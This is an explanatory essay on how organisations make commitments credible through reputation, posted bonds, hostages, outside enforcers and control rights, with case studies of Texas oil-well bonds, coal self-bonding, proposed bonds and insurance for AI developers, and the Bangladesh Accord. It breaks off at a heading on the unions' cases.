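# How Organisations Make Their Commitments Credible: Bonds, Hostages and Third-Party Enforcement

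## The commitment problem and the economics of solving it

A commitment problem arises when a promise is worth making now but will later be against the promiser's interest to keep, and others can foresee this. They then refuse to rely on the promise, and both sides lose whatever it would have made possible. Companies face this problem when they promise to clean up a site after the profits have gone, or to put safety ahead of a product launch. Governments face it when they promise not to seize what investors build. A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it even against its own interest. Economists have spent several decades working out which arrangements make commitments credible.

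Kreps's textbook chapter *Transaction cost economics and the firm* describes a glass-bottle maker that can cut costs by building its plant next door to the bottler that buys from it. Before the plant is built, each side has plenty of other possible partners, so the two agree on a fair price. Afterwards, the bottle maker has no equally good customer within reach, and the bottler can announce that it will pay less per bottle despite the contract. Because the bottle maker can foresee this, it will spend money on a rigid contract and on the means to enforce it. If those cost more than the shared site saves, it will not build there.

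The bottler may have been sincere when it signed, before the plant gave it the power to demand better terms from its neighbour.

### A test for promises

Some invented figures make the bottler's choice concrete. Say that it would gain $2 million by forcing the price down, and that a court which punished the breach would cost it $5 million. The bottle maker, afraid of losing its only nearby customer, has a 60% chance of suing and, if it sues, a 50% chance of winning. The bottler therefore faces a 30% chance of losing $5 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million, and it breaks its word. Write G for the gain from breaking a promise, L for the loss if someone punishes the breach, and q for the chance that someone catches and punishes it. A promiser who looks only at the money keeps the promise if

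q × L ≥ G

Here a penalty of $7 million would change the bottler's mind, and so would a q of 40%.

G is the promiser's gain from breaking the promise, measured when the promise falls due, and it can be many times what anyone expected at the signing. L is the promiser's own loss from breaking it, however much the victim is harmed. A company with no money left has almost nothing to lose in court, which is one reason Texas makes oil companies post bonds for their wells in advance.

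q hides the most. Somebody has to notice the breach, have the right to act on it, find it worthwhile to act, and then succeed. Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim to court standing, and if nobody harmed by a breach has standing, q in court is zero however large the damages would have been. Having the right is often not enough. Rogerson (1981) pointed out that a contract can be enforceable in law and unenforceable in practice, because a lawsuit costs too much relative to what the victim would recover, or because writing the promised actions down precisely enough for a judge costs too much in the first place.

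The test leaves out conscience. Many managers would feel bad about breaking a promise, so breaking one is worth less to them than the cash it brings. But outsiders can rarely check whether a manager would feel this way, and managers get replaced, so it is safer to rely on a promise that passes the test without counting conscience.

Another way to make a promise credible is to take the choice away. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two kinds of credibility in a 1991 essay, which North summarises in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*. A commitment has motivational credibility if the promiser still wants to honour it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if the promiser cannot do otherwise, because somebody coerces performance or because the promiser has lost the discretion to choose. The usual example of imperative credibility is Ulysses, who had his crew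 tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sánchez-Cuenca similarly divides commitments into those that restrict the promiser's own discretion and those that attach costs to some of its choices.

North applies the distinction to an absolute ruler. His subjects would work harder, and he would collect more revenue, if he let them keep part of what they produce, but they know that he may one day confiscate all of it. He can keep restraint profitable for himself, which works as long as he cares about future revenue. If a war empties the treasury, he cares less about future revenue and confiscation looks attractive. Or he can hand rights and coercive power to his subjects' representatives, after which he is no longer free to take what he likes.

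Promises of the first kind have to pass the q × L ≥ G test each time the organisation is tempted to break them. Promises of the second kind depend on how hard the binding is to undo. Ulysses' crew could have untied him, and the arrangement held only because they had wax in their ears and orders to ignore him. Most organisations that say they have bound themselves can likewise be released if certain other people agree. Changing or cancelling a commitment by agreement of those entitled to enforce it is called renegotiation, and it matters most where those people are not the ones the promise protects. North and Barry Weingast made a related point about seventeenth-century England in an abstract reproduced in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*. They argued that the same rules have very different effects depending on whether a sovereign can readily revise them.

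### Reputation

Many business promises are backed only by the prospect of more business. An organisation's reputational bond is the future profit or goodwill it loses if others see it break its word. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how large that bond has to be.

The model has no courts to enforce contracts. Firms sell a product whose quality buyers can judge only after buying it, apart from a minimum level that anyone can check in the shop. A firm can therefore charge the high-quality price and ship the minimum. The other assumptions favour buyers: all of them learn of any cheating by the next period, they never forget it, and a firm caught cheating cannot return to the industry under a new name.

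Ordinary competition does not keep firms honest. It drives the price down to the cost of production, so a firm that can resell its machines and cancel its leases loses nothing if its customers leave. With no future profit to serve as a bond, the firm cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than a minimum-quality product is worth, so the better product disappears from the market.

The remedy is a price above cost. The premium gives an honest firm a stream of profit that stops when it cheats. In simplified form, with a premium profit of π a year and a yearly discount rate of r, the stream is worth π/r today, and reputation secures the promise while

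π/r ≥ G

This is the earlier test with L = π/r and q = 1, since every buyer is sure to find out. A firm earning a premium of $10 million a year, at a discount rate of 10%, has a reputational bond of $100 million and will not cheat for a gain smaller than that.

Much of the protection comes from profits in distant years, so it shrinks quickly if the firm may not survive to earn them. Suppose that at the end of each year, after the firm has collected its profit, there is a 20% chance that it closes for reasons unrelated to whether it kept its promises. This risk adds to the discount rate, and the bond falls to $10 million divided by 0.30, or about $33 million. Expected growth, by contrast, increases the bond. Klein and Leffler note that a firm whose customers expect its sales to rise needs a smaller premium. With profits growing at 5% a year, the same $10 million would support a bond of $200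 million. A thriving firm's promise is therefore more credible than that of an otherwise identical firm in trouble, even if the people who run them are equally honest.

If everybody knows when the firm will close, the bond disappears. In the last period there are no later sales to lose, so the firm cheats, and buyers, expecting this, pay only for minimum quality. The firm then has no future premium to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler add that the premium can still work if buyers know that firms do not last for ever but cannot tell which period will be the last.

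In Klein and Leffler's account, a price above cost attracts new competitors. The newcomers cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers take a lower price as a sign that the seller has too little to lose. They compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if the firm's name does, such as signs, logos, advertising and a carpet cut to fit one shop. Eventually the price premium yields only a normal return on that spending. Klein and Leffler call this brand-name capital an "explicit hostage", and it explains how expensive and apparently pointless display can reassure a sensible customer.

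Reputation has two weaknesses as a way of securing promises. The first is that customers may not punish a breach that harms someone else. In the model, the firm cheats its own customers, who punish it by leaving. When the harm falls on others, such as the neighbours of a leaking well, customers may never hear of it or may keep buying anyway. If a breach has only a one-in-four chance of costing the firm its premium, a premium worth $100 million deters the firm only as much as a certain loss of $25 million would.

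The other weakness is that the bond does not grow when G does, because its size depends on the profits of ordinary trade. Customers can pay a bigger premium to guard against a temptation they can estimate, although a cheat collects the higher price too. (Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still works unless the cheat can expand its output by more than twenty times, at an interest rate of 5%.) But suppose the firm with the $100 million bond has resisted temptations of $20 million for years, and then a new market opens in which breaking its promise is worth $400 million. Its annual premium is still $10 million, so its bond is still $100 million. Its long record of honesty, though genuine, shows only that it had not yet faced a large enough temptation. Anyone who relies on AI companies' public safety pledges has to allow for such a jump.

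MacLeod later qualified the theory further in a survey of how incomplete contracts are enforced, finding that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on the kind of good traded, and that performance pay or better law would often be more effective.

### Hostages and posted bonds

When a promiser would gain more by breaking a promise than it would lose in reputation, it can add to what it stands to lose by posting a hostage, which is anything it values and puts at risk to secure the promise. The most familiar kind is a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the promiser hands over in advance and forfeits if it breaks the promise. This can work even if the parties will never deal with each other again. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) illustrates the idea with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to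 release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to a blackmailable act or, if he has none to confess, to commit one in front of the kidnapper.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) brought hostages into the economics of ordinary contracts, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) sets out the model in full. In the model, a supplier makes a specialised part for one buyer at a price of 80. The supplier must first spend 30 on equipment that has no other use, then another 50 to produce the part if the buyer confirms the order. Between the order and the delivery, the buyer learns what the part is worth to it.

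By then the supplier has already spent the 30, so the only remaining cost is the 50 to produce the part, and production is efficient whenever the part is worth at least 50 to the buyer. A buyer who can cancel for free will do so whenever the part is worth less than the price of 80. This leaves the supplier with a loss of 30 and prevents efficient trades when the part is worth between 50 and 80. Suppose instead that the buyer posts a hostage of 30, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. If the part is worth 55, the buyer loses 25 by taking delivery at 80 and 30 by cancelling, so it takes delivery. It does so whenever the part is worth at least 50, which is the efficient rule.

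The supplier breaks even with or without a hostage, so the buyer gets the benefit of committing itself. Suppose the part is equally likely to be worth 140 or 60 to the buyer. Without a hostage, the supplier knows that the buyer will cancel half the time and must charge 110 to cover its losses.

| Arrangement | Part worth 140 | Part worth 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage of 30, price 80: buyer | takes it, gains 60 | takes it, loses 20 | gains 20 |
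| Hostage of 30, price 80: supplier | breaks even | breaks even | breaks even |
| No hostage, price 110: buyer | takes it, gains 30 | cancels, 0 | gains 15 |
| No hostage, price 110: supplier | gains 30 | loses 30 | breaks even |

That is why hostages can appear without anyone demanding them. A hostage can also be too big. If the buyer stood to forfeit 60, it would take delivery of a part worth 25 even though making it would cost a further 50. In a contract like this one, the right penalty prevents the breaches that waste value and allows the others.

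Cash is the ideal hostage in the simplest model, but it causes problems when the holder is also tempted to cheat. A supplier who will keep 30 if the deal collapses has a reason to make it collapse, by withholding information, performing only to the letter of the contract, or finding a technicality. It might also claim to have spent 30 on equipment when it spent 10. This is why the old advice is to choose a hostage that is valuable to the giver and worthless to the holder. Williamson gives the example of a king who cherishes two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because the other side is less likely to want to keep her.

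In a modern example from Raub, an employer pays to train a new professional and fears that the employee will leave. The employee can sign a clause promising to repay the training costs on leaving, but the employer would then receive money from a resignation and perhaps have a motive to provoke one. Alternatively, the employee can buy a house near the office. Leaving would then mean selling it and moving the family again, and the employer would gain nothing from that.

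A hostage that is worthless to its holder still deters the giver from breaking the deal, but it doesn't compensate the holder when the deal fails for reasons that no deterrent could prevent. Suppose the example also includes a one-in-five chance that the buyer's market collapses and the part is worth nothing. With a cash hostage, the supplier still recovers its 30 and can go on charging 80, but with a keepsake it recovers nothing and has to raise the price to 87.5 to break even. Williamson's model therefore requires a hostage that the supplier values in full. He recommends the ugly princess where the purpose is to sort reliable partners from unreliable ones, or where the holder is likely to abuse its position. The holder of a worthless hostage also gains nothing by carrying out the forfeit, so it may not bother. Many real bonds avoid the dilemma by leaving the money with a third party.

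Raub states that a hostage binds only if it is worth more to the promiser than the gain from abusing trust. This is the q × L ≥ G test with certain forfeiture. He also finds an upper limit on the hostage's value: if the promiser can lose it through bad luck, without cheating, it will refuse to post a very valuable one. If posting a hostage is less of a burden for reliable promisers than for unreliable ones, willingness to post one can reveal who is reliable.

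Two papers tested whether people behave as the theory predicts. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) derived the conditions under which posting a hostage makes cooperation rational for selfish players, then tested predictions from that model in several experiments. The results supported both subgame perfect equilibrium and maximin as accounts of how people choose. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody relies on a threat or promise that its maker would not carry out when the time came. Maximin is the cautious habit of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A companion paper, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), set the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated than if both did.

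Raub's later survey, which also draws on experiments by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, adds that hostages which compensate the other player have a strong effect on trust and cooperation. The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain this, because if a hostage is large enough to prevent cheating, the other player will never need the compensation. Players who focus on the worst case would want it anyway. The finding suggests that a bond payable to the victims may win more trust than an equal fine that doesn't go to them. In these games, though, the rules determine when a player forfeits a hostage, while outside the laboratory the parties often dispute this.

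### Outside enforcers

A third-party enforcer is a court, arbitrator, regulator, trustee or other outsider with power to punish or prevent a breach. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked what such an outsider could achieve without bailiffs to enforce its rulings.

Their inspiration was the law merchant, the commercial code of medieval Europe, and particularly the Champagne fairs. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) describes six fairs a year, held in rotation among four towns, which reached their height in the thirteenth century. A merchant could sell poor cloth there, leave before the buyer unrolled it, and never come back. If he did, a judge could rule against him but could not detain him or seize his goods.

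Milgrom and colleagues begin with two extremes. If every trader knows how every other has behaved, no judge is necessary, because the next trader to meet a cheat will punish him, even if that trader is a stranger to the victim. If traders know nothing about each other's past and never meet twice, everyone cheats at every opportunity. The two cases differ in how much information traders have, and information is costly to gather. The model therefore adds a judge who keeps records.

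1. Before dealing, a trader may pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other party has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A trader whom the other has cheated may appeal to the judge at his own expense, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand.
4. The judge investigates and, if the complaint is valid, awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
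6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks.

Each step gives someone a selfish reason to do what the community needs. Traders pay for the enquiry because without it they lose the right to appeal, and a partner who knows this will cheat them. Victims bother to complain because they expect to collect. Cheats pay the judgment because nobody will deal honestly with them again if they don't.

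One of the paper's numerical examples shows how high the costs can be before the system fails. An honest trade earns 1, cheating an honest partner earns 7, an enquiry costs one third and a complaint costs 3. Half of any damages the cheat pays is lost before reaching the victim. Each round of trade is worth 90% as much as the one before, so all future honest trade is worth about 6 after fees. The judge sets damages that cost the cheat 6 and give the victim 3. This leaves the cheat with 1, no more than he would have made honestly, and just covers the victim's cost of complaining. The cheat only just prefers paying to exclusion. A smaller award would not deter him, and a larger one would make him leave for good without paying the victim anything.

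That ceiling applies to every enforcer without coercive power. The medieval judge raises q in the test by making sure that traders hear about breaches, but L is still only the value of staying in the trade, as it was for Klein and Leffler. When states later took over commercial justice, they could seize property and jail debtors, which raised L beyond that value. Merchants also no longer had to look up one another's records.

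The analysis so far assumes that the judge is honest. Milgrom and colleagues then let him threaten to report an honest trader as a defaulter unless the trader pays a bribe. A trader who pays once expects to face demands forever, so he refuses and skips that round's enquiry, which loses the judge a fee. The judge's future fees thus serve as his reputational bond. For this to work, the future must be worth somewhat more than is needed to keep the merchants honest, and the figures in the example, which are just sufficient for the merchants, fall slightly short. A trader who pays a small bribe, cheats his partner and leaves the trade for good makes about 6.7 less the bribe, against 6 for refusing. He would therefore pay, so the judge can profit from extortion.

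A harder case, by the paper's own account, is a trader with an unpaid judgment who offers the judge a share of his next swindle for keeping quiet about the judgment. Both gain from the bribe, and the victim has not yet met either of them. The same problem can arise wherever an enforcer's income or appointment depends on the organisation it is supposed to police. Using an outside enforcer creates a second commitment problem that also has to be solved.

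Historians have disputed the story behind the model. Edwards and Ogilvie examined how the Champagne fairs enforced contracts and concluded that public institutions enforced them, and that the fairs' success and decline both depended on the policies of the public authorities. According to a column in Naked Capitalism (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and the institutions available to traders included a dedicated public court. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions research that questions whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. The original article is less vulnerable to these criticisms than its reputation suggests, because it allows that the judge might be a local official, describes the local lord appointing judges and taxing transactions, and notes that the fairs locked up merchants they caught cheating. It also calls its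 model a stylisation with no particular place or date. The model's logic about information and incentives still holds, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants can sustain large-scale trade among strangers without public courts.

### Control rights

All these devices leave the decision with the promiser and are meant to deter the wrong choice. A control right instead moves the decision to someone else, by giving them a legal power to decide or veto, such as the power to elect directors, that is separate from any claim on the profits. In Kreps's simple example, a bottler buys the bottle plant and hires the bottle maker to run it. The parties then no longer need to write down what happens when plastic replaces glass, because the owner decides, within legal limits.

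This is Shepsle's imperative credibility in legal form, and its advantage is that it does not depend on the size of G. A director without the votes cannot sell the company whether the offer is $1 million or $10 billion. It depends instead on the holder of the right, who must learn of the decision in time, want to block it, and withstand whatever the promiser offers or threatens. Those who can amend the documents may also take the right away.

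Organisations have tried most of these ideas, usually in combination:

- Public pledges backed by reputation. Among AI developers the main example is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models and for the safeguards required at given levels of danger.
- Posted bonds, as with the plugging of oil wells in Texas.
- Contracts that send disputes to a binding arbitrator, which clothing brands signed with unions over factory safety in Bangladesh.
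- Promises written into the sale of a company, such as those that Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind sought from their buyers.
- Golden shares, which have little or no economic value but carry a veto or appointment power over a company. Governments have used them in privatisations and at U.S. Steel.
- Control by a body with no stake in the profits. It can be a nonprofit board, as at OpenAI, or a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect most of its board.
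- Legal duties that public officials can enforce. State attorneys general police charitable purposes, and newer statutes hold AI companies to the safety rules that they publish. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit, also takes on a legal duty, though its worth depends on who has standing to enforce it.

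## Cash bonds: oil and gas wells in Texas

Anyone who drills an oil or gas well in Texas must plug it once it is no longer useful, sealing the hole so that oil, gas and salt water cannot escape. Unplugged wells can contaminate drinking water and leak methane. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a research digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

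The cost of plugging a well falls due when the well has stopped earning anything. A company with plenty of productive wells will usually pay, because the state can sue it and stop it from operating. A company whose wells are all nearly dry has little to lose from a lawsuit or a shutdown. It can go bankrupt or stop filing its paperwork, and leave behind an orphaned well that the state has to plug. The threat of damages does not deter a firm that could never pay them, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. *An "inescapable obligation"*, a thesis on oil and gas bankruptcies, found that 33% of the operators in its survey of 2015 bankruptcies abandoned properties with unmet cleanup duties, creating 285 orphaned wells in eight states.

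### How a surety bond works

Texas tries to secure some of the money in advance. An operator must file a surety bond, a bank's letter of credit or a cash deposit with the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas.

With a surety bond, the operator pays a yearly fee to a surety company, which promises the state a fixed sum if the operator fails to plug its wells. When an operator defaults, the Commission declares the bond forfeited and collects from the surety, which then tries to recover the money from the operator. Because it will recover little from a bankrupt operator, the surety checks each operator before setting a price. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers consider a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. A weak or careless firm pays more, and it may have to put up collateral or be unable to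 get a bond at all. The operator therefore pays each year for a risk that it could otherwise have escaped by going bankrupt later.

The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Summary of Requirements and Responsibilities* lists modest bond amounts: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. An operator that only runs wells can instead post $2 per foot of their combined depth.

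Two other rules close obvious loopholes. Under the Commission's instructions for *Individual & Blanket Performance Bonds Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005), an operator that sells a well stays responsible for it until the buyer has filed enough security of its own. A bond must also last until 150 days after the operator's annual registration expires, so the two cannot lapse together.

### What the requirement did

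From 1991 Texas had only a partial bond requirement. A law passed in June 2001 extended it to all operators. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses this change to measure the effects of bonds.

Oil prices also drive firms out of business, so Boomhower had to separate their effect from that of the bonds. Each operator had to post its bond when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the Commission had assigned the renewal months long before. In September 2002, for example, some firms had posted bonds and others had not, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. Boomhower could therefore compare the two groups' output in the same month. For closures, he looked for a jump in March 2002 after allowing for prices. As a check, he also compared Texas with Louisiana, which a national shock would have affected too. The data,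 described in the article's online appendix, cover 10,489 operators.

The requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by between 5.3 and 6.6 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. The comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5 points. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms, as the appendix's yearly exit rates show for operators that were already producing before 1997:

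| Year from March | All operators | Smallest fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (bonds fall due) | 14.9% | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 4.3% |

A $25,000 bond could do this because a fifth of Texas operators had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. If no surety would cover one of these firms, it had to put up roughly a year's revenue in cash.

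Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Boomhower ran the same test on the three years before and the three years after and found that licence renewal had no measurable effect in those years. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The smallest 60% of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases in the year they became bonded, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years.

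The environmental results are larger. Firms that closed before the requirement took hold left behind about 0.08 orphaned wells for each lease they had operated; those that closed afterwards left about 0.025. Weighted by the number of leases, orphaning fell by 65% and violations of water-protection rules by 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

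The orphaned-well estimate is the most reliable. Boomhower could match every orphaned well to an operator, but only about half of the blowout records had a usable identifier, so the blowout estimate is based on statewide totals. The estimates for blowouts and violations also start from June 2001, nine months before the first bonds were due, which relies on the assumption that firms changed their behaviour in anticipation. The orphaned-well data are also incomplete, because they come from a 2014 list that omits wells the state had already plugged. This probably makes the improvement look too small, because the state had had more time to plug the older wells.

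The bond requirement in Texas drove out careless firms by charging them for a risk they had been passing to the public. It also gave the firms that stayed a reason to take more care, since a bad record would raise the price of next year's bond. The exit figures show the departures clearly, but the extra care is harder to isolate. Even the fall in orphaning comes from comparing firms that closed before the requirement with firms that had survived it, and the survivors were probably better run to begin with. The American Economic Association's summary attributes the drop in violations to both the departures and the extra care.

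If a bond only drove firms out, it would do some harm, because it would also remove some careful operators that were too small for a surety to find the paperwork worthwhile.

### Bonds that stopped growing

Texas still has the bonds, and its number of orphaned wells is growing. The count rose from 8,347 to 10,029 in the year to August 2025, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025), which attributes much of the longer-term increase to volatility in the energy industry. By July 2026 the count had reached 12,185, according to the Commission's *Monthly State-Funded Plugging, Pollution Abatement and Salvage Activities* (2026).

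Volatility is part of the explanation, but a bond is supposed to work even in a bad year, and Texas's bonds have become very small. John McFarland, an oil and gas lawyer, notes that the legislature last revised the amounts in 1991. *Monthly Report of State Managed Well Plugging Activities* (Lindley, 2026) shows that the state paid $88.3 million to plug 1,594 wells, or about $55,400 each. At that price, the $50,000 bond that an operator with 99 wells posts would not cover plugging even one. The state pays more than an operator would, because it rarely knows what is down the hole. *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, by the law firm GDHM, reports that a state review of the Commission estimated that bonds covered only 15.9% of costs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too low.

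The bands also let an operator with 11 wells acquire 88 more without increasing its bond, which makes it a convenient buyer for a larger company's ageing wells. In a working paper summarised in the NBER digest, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than those that had not, and wells that went to small firms were the least likely to be plugged. Some of these sales make sense, since small firms also keep old wells producing for longer.

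In 2026, New Mexico responded to the same problem by raising its bond to $150,000 a well for the wells most likely to be abandoned, according to Peltz (2026), who writes for an environmental group that campaigned for the change. Texas has so far changed the deadline instead. Under a 2025 law, wells more than 25 years old generally cannot sit idle for more than 15 years, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that enforcement must begin in September 2027. A firm deadline makes a breach easier to prove, but it does not help if the company has no money to comply.

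### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Federal law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but it lets states accept a self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay, backed by its balance sheet rather than collateral. Between August 2015 and April 2016, three of the largest coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. Insurance Journal (2016), citing securities filings, put their self-bonds at roughly $3.6 billion, while WORC's campaign report *Now is the time to end self bonding* gives $2.3 billion. Peabody's share was nearly $1.4 billion, according to HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up*. The public could have lost these sums if the companies had shut down, but Alpha and Arch kept mining while they restructured their debts.

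When a self-bond is needed, it fails the test q × L ≥ G, where q is the chance of punishment, L is the loss and G is the gain from breaking the promise. A coal company has little reason to abandon its mines until it is failing, and by then it no longer has the money to lose, so L falls to zero.

Regulators were supposed to demand proper security before then, but Wyoming let a parent company qualify for self-bonding on a subsidiary's accounts. Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind* reported that Arch still qualified as it entered bankruptcy, although the parent had not met the standard itself since 2012. GAO recommended an end to self-bonding (Environmental Protection, *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding*, 2018). GAO noted that Congress had still not passed a law to end it by February 2026.

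### What a bond needs

A credible bond needs a solvent third party, which was missing in the case of coal. It also needs a forfeit that keeps pace with the cost of keeping the promise, and Texas has let its forfeit fall behind that cost.

An official must also be able to measure the breach. Wells meet this condition, since anyone can check whether a well has produced in the past year and whether it has been plugged. Even so, of 22,604 idle wells that broke the Commission's rules in August 2025, only 1,580 were at any stage of enforcement or collection.

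Finally, whoever holds the bond should have no motive to seize it wrongly. The Texas bonds easily meet this condition, partly because they are so small. A regulator that seized $25,000 without cause could be left with a $55,000 plugging job. That risk may instead make the regulator too slow to declare a default.

### Bonds and insurance for AI developers

An AI developer could cause more harm than it could pay for, and several writers have proposed remedies borrowed from insurance. Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to carry liability insurance. He opposes a rival plan in which developers choose and pay private safety auditors. An insurer could lose its own capital if it judged a developer too leniently, much like a surety in Texas.

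Ordinary insurers may not be able to cover the largest risks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for unintended behaviour by present-day AI systems, with riskier developers paying higher yields. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, giving each a reason to worry about the others' safety.

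A catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk, whereas a posted bond would put the developer's own money at risk. The developer bears the risk of a catastrophe bond only through the yield it pays. Once it has sold the bond at a fixed yield, it has less reason to be careful until it needs to sell another. Insurance has the same weakness between renewals. Both also pay out after harm, whereas many of AI developers' promises are about what they will do beforehand, such as testing a model before release. A posted bond could cover such a promise, with the developer losing the money if it skipped the tests, whether or not anyone was hurt. No frontier developer appears to have posted one. It is harder to tell from outside what insurance developers have, because companies seldom publish their policies.

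How big would such a bond have to be? Take a developer that has promised to hold back a model until it passes certain tests, and suppose that the tests reveal a fault that will take four months to fix. The figures are invented. The model would earn a profit of $500 million a month, and it will be obsolete on the same date whenever it launches, so the delay costs $2 billion. Customers who switch to a rival in the meantime cost another $1 billion. G is therefore $3 billion, and the bond has to be at least G divided by q. If a surety charged 2% a year:

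| Chance that someone proves the breach (q) | Smallest bond that deters it | Yearly fee at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 billion | $600 million |
| 50% | $6 billion | $120 million |
| 90% | $3.3 billion | $67 million |

Any other penalty, such as a statutory fine or lost business, would count towards the same total. The table shows how much the size of the bond depends on inspection. If the developer controls the test results, q may be close to its value in the top row, where the bond is $30 billion, and few sureties could back that amount. An inspector with full access to the results could bring the bond down to $3.3 billion and would be worth paying several hundred million dollars a year.

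The fee may not be the main cost, because whether a model has passed a safety test is much easier to dispute than whether a well has been plugged. If an honest developer faced a 5% chance each year of losing a $6 billion bond over an ambiguous result, its expected loss would be $300 million a year, more than twice the fee. Raub's upper limit on hostages applies here, and a developer would have good reason to refuse the bond unless the promise were as easy to check as a plugged well. The bond would also need regular revision, because $6 billion would be as far out of date as the bonds Texas set in 1991 if the next model were worth ten times as much.

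## Binding arbitration: garment factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people, most of them workers in its garment factories. Clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh came under pressure to promise safer factories. Such a promise is hard to believe, because repairs take years, the brands don't own the buildings, and the public soon stops watching. A brand can quietly break it by bargaining down a supplier's price until the supplier can't afford fire doors, then ignoring that they are missing.

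Brands made the promise in two separate contracts. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, signed that May, was a five-year contract between trade unions and mostly European brands. Mainly North American retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July, and only the companies were parties to its contract. By March 2014 the Accord had more than 150 brands and close to 1,700 factories, and the Alliance had 26 companies and a little over 700 factories (Anupindi, 2014).

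### How the Accord worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) transferred inspections from the brands to a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. A steering committee hired the inspector but could not interfere with the inspector's visits or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the committee, and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, supplied a neutral chair. The brands paid for the programme in proportion to what they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

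After finding locked fire exits in a shirt factory, for example, the inspector had two weeks to send a report to the managers, the workers' representatives and the brands, and then at most six weeks to publish it with any repair plan. The brands had to require the factory to make the repairs by fixed dates and, if it closed for the work, to keep paying its workers for up to six months. Workers could report hazards to the inspector in confidence, and the brands had to make suppliers respect workers' right to refuse unsafe work.

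Each brand also had to make the repairs affordable for its factories, either by negotiating prices and other terms or by other means, such as a loan or a direct payment. For the first two years it had to order at least as much from its main suppliers as before, as long as this was commercially viable and the factory met its terms. Otherwise a brand could have avoided the expense by moving its orders to another country. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

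A union that believed a brand was neglecting these duties could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, in which private judges give a ruling that both sides have agreed in advance to accept. The winner could enforce the award in the courts of the losing party's home country under the New York Convention, a treaty on recognising foreign arbitral awards. Those courts can seize assets, unlike the judge in the law merchant model.

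The published reports named factories but did not link them to brands. A shopper could learn that a factory had locked exits without learning whose shirts it made, so individual brands faced little reputational pressure. The steering committee did receive the brands' supplier lists, and unions held as many seats on it as companies did. Enforcement against an individual brand therefore depended mostly on the unions.

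### The unions' two cases

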